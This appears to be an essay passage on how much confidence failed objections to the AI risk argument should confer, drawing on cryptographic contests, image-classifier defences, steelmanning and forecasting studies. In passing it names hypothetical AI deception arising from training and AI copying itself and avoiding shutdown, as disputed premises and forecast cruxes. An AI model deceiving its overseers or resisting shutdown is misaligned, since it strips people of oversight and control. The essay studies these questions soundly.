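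Nobody knows how much work the contestants did, either. Schneier asks whether ten people who each spend 100 hours do 1,000 hours of analysis between them, or whether they all try the same things. They also might not be competent. If nobody wins, Schneier writes, "it just means that no one won". Counting critics of AI risk raises the same difficulty, because a hundred of them may share a blind spot.

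His best example is FEAL, an encryption algorithm from the 1980s. Its designers published an encrypted file and offered a prize for decoding it. Nobody ever won, but the contest was not a severe test in Mayo's sense, since cryptographers repeatedly broke the algorithm by other methods and everyone came to agree that it was badly flawed.

Schneier thinks people should judge a system by how much expert analysis it has survived. That is better advice, but it can still mislead.

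### SIKE, AES and 69 encryption schemes

In 2017 the US standards agency, NIST, published 69 proposals for cryptography that could withstand quantum computers. One was SIKE, which was based on a mathematical problem that researchers had studied for about a decade. A 2021 paper in its favour, cited in Asecuritysite's *The Castryck-Decru Attack on SIDH* (2022), mentioned "a decade" of the problem in its title. SIKE passed three rounds of review, and in July 2022 NIST chose it for a fourth.

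A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE. According to the published version of their paper, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022), the attack breaks SIKE's lowest security level in about ten minutes on a single processor core. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) adds that their program solved a $50,000 challenge set by Microsoft in less than five minutes and broke the highest security level in about 20 hours. Decru and a different co-author later reduced those 20 hours to 11 seconds.

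The other 68 proposals matter more than SIKE, which is easy to single out for its dramatic ending. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, tracked what happened to all 69. He chose the whole set because NIST had fixed it in advance, which left him little room to select interesting failures. He counted a scheme as broken only if researchers had published an attack clearly easier than breaking AES-128, a version of the standard method for encrypting data.

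| Group of schemes | Number | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All proposals from 2017 | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Not broken during the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Of those 48, chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Of those 48, not chosen | 20 | 2 (10%) |

In *Crypto horror stories*, Bernstein and Lange (2020) count eight submissions that researchers had attacked by the end of 2017, within days of publication. By the end of the first round, about a year later, researchers had broken 21.

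These figures allow a rough estimate of the detection rate, which we can't measure for critics of AI risk. Of the 33 schemes now known to be breakable, first-round attackers exposed 21, or 64%. Surviving the first round therefore multiplied the odds that a scheme was secure by 2.75, raising the probability from 52% to 75%. The factor of 2.75 is probably too high, because some of the 36 unbroken schemes may have flaws that nobody has found. If 12 of them do, the factor is only about 1.9.

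Surviving a year of public attack by specialists was therefore much stronger evidence than surviving a thousand casual objections from people with a shared blind spot, which had a joint ratio of 1.11. But a quarter of those that survived the specialists' attacks were still breakable.

NIST's choices did worse than a random selection from the surviving schemes probably would have. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured faster schemes, or that its choices may have attracted more attackers. He notes that four of the ten failures used the same kind of mathematics and were broken by the same attack. Schemes built on the same idea can have the same flaw, so the earlier survival of these four was not four independent pieces of evidence.

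AES has a much better record. NIST chose it from 15 candidates after years of public analysis, and Bernstein (2023) cites an estimate that about a third of those candidates were broken within a year. The experts who examined AES could therefore find flaws in such designs when they existed. The design has been public ever since, and it protects so much of the world's data that anyone who broke it would become famous. After more than two decades, nobody has published a fast way to break it.

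That is strong evidence, though not proof, that no easy attack exists. Experts had also scrutinised SIKE for years, but it relied on a more specialised area of mathematics, so probably fewer people could attack it. The length of the two records alone would not have revealed this difference.

### Defences for image classifiers

Machine learning researchers have had a similar experience with image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a picture. A change too slight for people to notice can make the program mistake a cat for a lorry. Researchers have proposed many defences against such changes, usually with tests in which the defence holds.

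Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. They defeated six completely and one partially, while keeping to the conditions under which each defence claimed to work. (They left out two defences with mathematical guarantees and one that made a more modest claim.)

Researchers then began testing their defences much harder. In 2017 almost none used attacks designed for the specific defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. To see whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences from major conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). All 13 did substantially worse than their designers had claimed. Tramèr and colleagues had chosen the defences to cover a variety of ideas and reported every result, not only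 the failures. They used only methods that were already well known.

The designers of these defences had sincerely looked for weaknesses, and peer reviewers had accepted their work. But the designers were attacking something they had built and hoped would succeed. Proponents who write objections to their own argument are in a similar position, so their failure to find a good one should count as weaker evidence than the failure of a capable opponent.

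The two defences that Athalye and colleagues did not defeat in 2018 used closely related approaches. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes this kind of defence as robust, although it works poorly for large models and makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures. Such defences have withstood years of determined attack, so they deserve more confidence than a defence that has passed only its designers' tests.

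### How far the comparison with AI risk goes

In these fields, surviving scrutiny was evidence of soundness to the extent that capable people had tried hard to find a flaw. An unclaimed prize was weak evidence, a year of expert attack was better evidence, and two decades of attack on AES was strong evidence. The same should hold for the AI risk argument.

These failure rates can't be applied directly to the AI risk argument, though. They range from a quarter of the encryption schemes that survived the first round to all 13 of the defences tested in 2020, and nobody knows which of these sets the argument most resembles. People also have more reason to run studies like these in fields where they already suspect many claims are wrong.

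A more serious difference is that these fields have agreed tests for a successful attack. Anyone could run Castryck and Decru's program and watch it recover the secret key. Kempe accepted Heawood's objection. Of the 13 teams whose defences Tramèr and colleagues attacked, 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked and one did not reply. In the AI debate, proponents and critics still disagree about which of the better-informed criticisms succeeded.

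This makes a record of failed objections less informative, even if the critics are just as good at finding flaws. Suppose critics of AI risk had the 64% detection rate of the first-round attackers, but proponents wrongly dismissed 60% of successful objections, as in the earlier example. Only about 26% of flawed arguments would then be recognised as flawed, and the likelihood ratio for surviving would fall from 2.75 to about 1.34.

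Security claims are also easier to refute than the AI risk argument. A scheme's designers claim that no practical attack exists, so a single practical attack refutes that claim, whereas a good objection may only weaken the AI risk argument.

Cryptographers know which version of a scheme has survived. After researchers broke a proposal called Picnic in the first round, its designers repaired it, and NIST selected the new version. Bernstein treated the repaired Picnic as a different scheme and did not count it among the 28 in his table. Proponents of the AI risk argument rarely keep such records when they revise it, so it is often unclear which version a failed objection addressed.

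## Steelmanning and organised criticism

Most of the objections that proponents of the AI risk argument answer don't come from capable critics who have tried hard to refute it. Proponents who want a harder test can build better objections themselves or recruit others to do so.

### Rules for hearing the other side

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that. He thought they should hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them and defends them in earnest, not only from their own teachers, with the refutations attached. By this standard, proponents' catalogues of objections are a poor place to learn what critics think. If an important truth has no opponents, Mill added, its defenders should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilled devil's advocate could find.

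In 2013, the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered more practical advice in a set of rules he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Before criticising people, we should restate their position so well that they thank us for it, which lets them decide whether we have understood it. Then we should list what we agree on and what we have learned from them.

These rules don't prevent anyone from answering a weak man. A proponent could restate the objection "AI has no body" to the full satisfaction of the person who raised it and still know nothing about the better critics. The fault that Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin described in 2006 is the choice of a weak opponent, and treating that opponent fairly doesn't correct it.

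In a 2011 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an *ideological Turing test* to measure how well people understand opposing views. The name comes from the test in which a computer tries to pass for a person. Paul Krugman, also an economist, had claimed that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room and pretend to be a liberal. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who the impostor was. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

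The judges have to hold the view being presented. One of Caplan's readers suspected that a liberal pretending to be a conservative would find it much easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives. Similarly, if a proponent summarises the case against AI risk and other proponents call the summary fair, we still don't know whether a critic would accept it.

*Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) describes an early attempt by a libertarian blogger to argue like a liberal. More readers thought the attempt failed than succeeded. The blogger pointed out that it wasn't a true test, because the readers knew they were reading a libertarian and were on their guard.

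Caplan also thought the test could help show which views are true. He wrote that a position is more likely to be correct if almost everyone who learns to explain it ends up agreeing, and less likely if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. This is the earlier reasoning about unconvinced experts, with a check that the expert has understood the argument. If a critic who could pass as a proponent of the AI risk argument still rejects it, that is stronger evidence against the argument than rejection by a critic who has never heard of instrumental convergence. But passing the test shows only that someone understands a view, since an actor could learn to impersonate a critic without checking whether the critic is right.

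### Repairing an objection yourself

Steelmanning goes beyond restating an objection accurately and tries to improve it. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a LessWrong post from January 2024, argues that people learn nothing from a flawed criticism if they only rebut it, whereas repairing it might expose a real weakness in their ideas. Programmers do something similar when they accept a colleague's suggested change to their code with corrections. The post also warns against requiring critics to pass an ideological Turing test (the "ITT" of the title) before they object, since this would make it harder for them to point out flaws.

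Objections to the AI risk argument are especially worth steelmanning because many of its critics have not studied it closely. An able outsider may notice something wrong but put it badly, and someone who knows the literature could then work out the rest of the objection.

The post was a reply to *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (Bensinger, 2022). Rob Bensinger considers steelmanning a useful skill, but not for most arguments. He says that what another person believes is a question of fact, and that a steelman replaces that belief with one that sounds more plausible. This makes the person's mistakes harder to notice and their real reasons harder to understand. He would rather people try to learn about the subject itself, pass each other's ideological Turing tests, and look for *cruxes*, the points that would change someone's mind.

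Bensinger quotes two prominent writers on AI risk who share his doubts. Holden Karnofsky finds that steelmen of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views", and Eliezer Yudkowsky says that steelmanning "usually ends up as weakmanning by comparison". If people who try to improve these writers' arguments miss the point, proponents who try to improve critics' arguments probably do too. Yudkowsky does think steelmanning is useful when someone has met only a garbled popular version of an idea and doesn't know what a smart person would say in its favour. Proponents who have heard an objection only from strangers on social media are in a similar position.

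A steelman is also limited by its builder's blind spots. Suppose that if the AI risk argument is flawed, there is a 30% chance that a particular proponent could see the flaw. If they spend a month building the best objection they can, and have a two-thirds chance of finding a flaw visible to them, their overall chance of finding it is 20%. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 in favour of the argument, which raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to 56%. However many colleagues with the same blind spots also found nothing, that probability could rise to at most 59%.

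That is still much better than answering the weakest critic, which raised the probability to only 50.5% in the earlier example, but worse than surviving a capable one, which raised it to 67%. So a proponent should talk to a capable critic if they can find one, and build a steelman if they can't. The figure of 0.2 may be too high, since the designers of image-classifier defences missed so many weaknesses in their own work.

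A commenter on the 2024 post suggested that steelmanning is best for positions rather than people. To find out whether AI is dangerous, it makes sense to look for the strongest arguments on both sides, whether or not anyone believes them. But a proponent who says the critics have failed is making a claim about people, and defeating an argument that none of those critics would recognise as their own doesn't support that claim.

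### Shermer's long sequence

Michael Shermer objected that doomsday scenarios need a long sequence of events, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse". A generous proponent might steelman this by saying that the argument for AI risk has five premises, and even if each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only 33% likely, so there will probably be no catastrophe.

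The steelman improves on Shermer's objection because it includes an estimate of how likely failure is. Shermer says only that any step could fail, which is true even of sequences that nearly always succeed. But the steelman is also easy to answer, because the argument is only that there is a serious chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control, and one in three is a serious chance. The proponent may conclude that even the best version of Shermer's objection fails.

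However, Shermer said the sequence was long, and the proponent chose to give it five steps. With 20 steps at 80% each, the chance of catastrophe is about 1%. "At any point" could also cover failures in the middle of a step, such as an engineer noticing something odd or a system's plan going wrong. The steelman left out both ideas because the proponent took its steps from the proponents' own version of the argument.

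The proponent can fairly reply that anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into more steps and giving each the same 80%. Smaller steps should usually be more probable, and 20 steps at 95% give 36%. A system whose first plan fails might also try again. So the two sides need to discuss how many separate things could prevent a catastrophe, and how likely each one is. Shermer's words raise that question, but the steelman already assumed an answer in the proponent's favour. Asking Shermer whether he accepted the steelman might have brought the question up.

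### The AI Worldviews Contest

Offering a prize is one way to hear from critics who believe what they say. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk that is now called Coefficient Giving, announced a contest for essays that could change its views. Entrants could write about when AI will transform the world or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy offered six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totalling $225,000. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the organiser, Schukraft, reported 135 submissions.

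Open Philanthropy listed the winners as Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, for a joint essay, and Quintin Pope, David Wheaton, Zach Freitas-Groff, Michael Cohen and Alex Bates. Their essays were much stronger than stock objections. Halperin and his co-authors argued that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected AI to transform the economy soon. Pope disputed a comparison between AI training and human evolution, a year before he and Belrose published their criticism of counting arguments. Wheaton put the chance that ordinary training would produce a deceptive system at less than 1%, which challenges Premises 3 and 4.

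The judges were supposed to reward essays for changing their beliefs, but the winning essays don't seem to have changed them much. On the forum copy of the winners' announcement, Schukraft wrote that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, who had been looking for the best challenges to their own worldview. He added that employees disagreed about AI and that others might have picked different winners. A reader pointed out that the rules had described how an essay could inform a judge, for example by changing their central estimate, and asked which beliefs had changed.

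The judges were Open Philanthropy employees. When someone objected, Schukraft replied in the comments on *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) that he was also worried about groupthink and had considered outside judges. He expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview. He thought the judges might miss an excellent point from someone with a radically different worldview because they were unfamiliar with that person's way of writing and reasoning.

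The prizes were large for an essay contest, but they averaged only $1,667 per submission, which pays for about 13 hours of an expert's time at Schneier's rate of $125 an hour. Some entrants may have worked much longer, particularly those who had started their essays for an earlier competition that never finished. Still, the contest was too small to show that no better objections existed. It probably raised the quality of criticism, since it gave able people a reason to write down their objections and submit them to readers who had promised to consider them.

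### Eight weeks of argument

Open Philanthropy gave a separate prize of $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, estimated the chances of various disasters. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that the superforecasters had not had time to absorb the arguments.

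The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, also funded by Open Philanthropy. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly recommended by people who work on the risk. The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would settle the disagreement.

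The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned experts on AI risk. Participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
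| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Participants who raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| Participants who lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

(A sixth sceptic raised an estimate only to correct a typing error.)

Even the small changes had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had shifted some probability from extinction to a takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason.

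That shift from extinction to takeover was possible because the project defined a catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for a million years. In the AI risk argument, a permanent loss of control is also a catastrophe, so the probability of a catastrophe under that broader definition should be somewhat higher than the figures in the table.

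Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the problem, since both groups summarised each other's arguments well. The calls also revealed views that a steelman might have got wrong. One sceptic said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", whereas a proponent imagining the best sceptic could easily have them dismiss a risk below 1% as too small to bother with.

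The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed more about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly and doubted arguments with many theoretical steps, though they said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The concerned participants gave theoretical arguments more weight, and pointed out that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

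### Small changes of mind

One explanation for these results is that the participants' positions were robust. People who have thought about AI for years have already heard most of the arguments and allowed for them, so they shouldn't change their minds when they hear them again. The other explanation is that each side discounted what the other said.

After eight weeks of discussion with capable opponents, both groups had hardly moved. An estimate of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% to odds of about 1 to 832, so their odds still differed by a factor of about 200. At least one estimate must have been far too high or far too low given the evidence available in 2023, so holding firm can't be a reliable sign that a position is right.

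Caplan's rule leads to a similar conclusion. Each group could explain the other's position and still rejected it, which counts against both positions. The right figure may then lie between 0.12% and 20%, but the rule can't be used to work out where.

Several of the concerned participants changed their estimates within weeks when governments started to respond to AI, so they were not simply stubborn. The sceptics' arguments may have failed to persuade them because they discounted those arguments, or because they had already heard them. To find out which, researchers could show participants arguments they had never met, some sound and some with a planted mistake. People with robust positions would change their minds in response to the sound arguments, whereas people who discount the other side would ignore both kinds.

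Small changes are also common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About a third said that they or their opponents had changed their views, about a quarter said they had not, and the rest gave a more complicated answer. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory. One said that people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". All of them had finished or nearly finished a project, so the sample probably leaves out the most stubborn scholars.

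A later account of the research on AI risk, in the journal *Risk Analysis*, covers two studies. According to the abstract on Wharton's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, neither the concerned group nor the sceptics changed their long-term estimates in either study. Since both groups kept their views, a proponent can't treat the concerned group's persistence as a victory over the sceptics.

### A public event and a machine debate

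In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented the case for AI risk for 13 minutes to about 180 people at Harvard University. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

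The audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

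Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate some objections, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. That would fit the idea that knowledgeable judges recognise good objections more often, but two people are far too few to show it.

The rise in confidence is also hard to interpret. Kestin and Soares consider it consistent with people updating their beliefs, but Tormala and Petty's students also became more certain when they resisted a message that was merely labelled as strong. No group heard the talk without the objections, so we can't tell whether the talk or the answers to the objections persuaded people. Mill would also have complained that the audience heard the objections from a moderator who had collected them, and that the only advocate on stage was the person answering them.

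Hearing two opposing advocates may help a judge more than hearing one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debates, in which AI systems argued opposite sides of a factual claim, with consultancy, in which a single AI system advised the judge. Among judges whose initial opinions were weak, 40.7% of those who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one after consultancy, compared with 11.8% after a debate. Among judges with strong opinions, the figures were 26.7% after consultancy and 13.1% after a debate.

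Debate was less clearly helpful to people who started out wrong. Among judges with strong opinions, 33.3% of wrong answers became right after a debate and 41.9% after consultancy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers could count these changes because they knew the correct answers, but nobody can check judges' answers about AI risk this way.

AI systems could also write objections to the AI risk argument, and it would be easier to measure what share of flaws they find than it is for human critics. Researchers could plant flaws in hundreds of similar arguments and count how many a model finds, a test few human experts would have the patience to take. A model that found 60% of the planted flaws would be a useful critic, provided that real flaws were no harder to find. But a thousand objections from one model would probably all miss the same flaws, and a proponent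 could publish only the objections that are easy to answer.

### A checklist for defeated objections

Someone who learns that an objection to the AI risk argument has failed can ask five questions before becoming more confident.

1. **Who made it?** An objection from a critic who believes it counts for more than a proponent's steelman, unless critics have accepted the steelman as their own view. It also matters who picked this critic, and from how many.
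2. **What did they know?** A critic needs to know about the step they are attacking. Someone who can judge whether companies will deploy risky systems (Premise 2) may know little about what training does to a system's goals (Premise 3).
3. **How hard did they try?** A month spent looking for a flaw is worth more than a remark in an interview, even if both produce the same sentence.
4. **Which premise did it reach?** Many objections reach none of them. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about discussions of AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the points in dispute into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Defeating a moral objection to spending money on AI safety doesn't make a factual premise more likely. If the objection did reach a premise, its failure supports that premise only, and only in the version that the critic attacked.
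5. **Who judged the outcome?** The best sign that an objection has failed is that the critic withdraws it, as Kempe withdrew his proof. A neutral judge who understands the subject is the next best. If only proponents have declared it a failure, it may have succeeded without their noticing.
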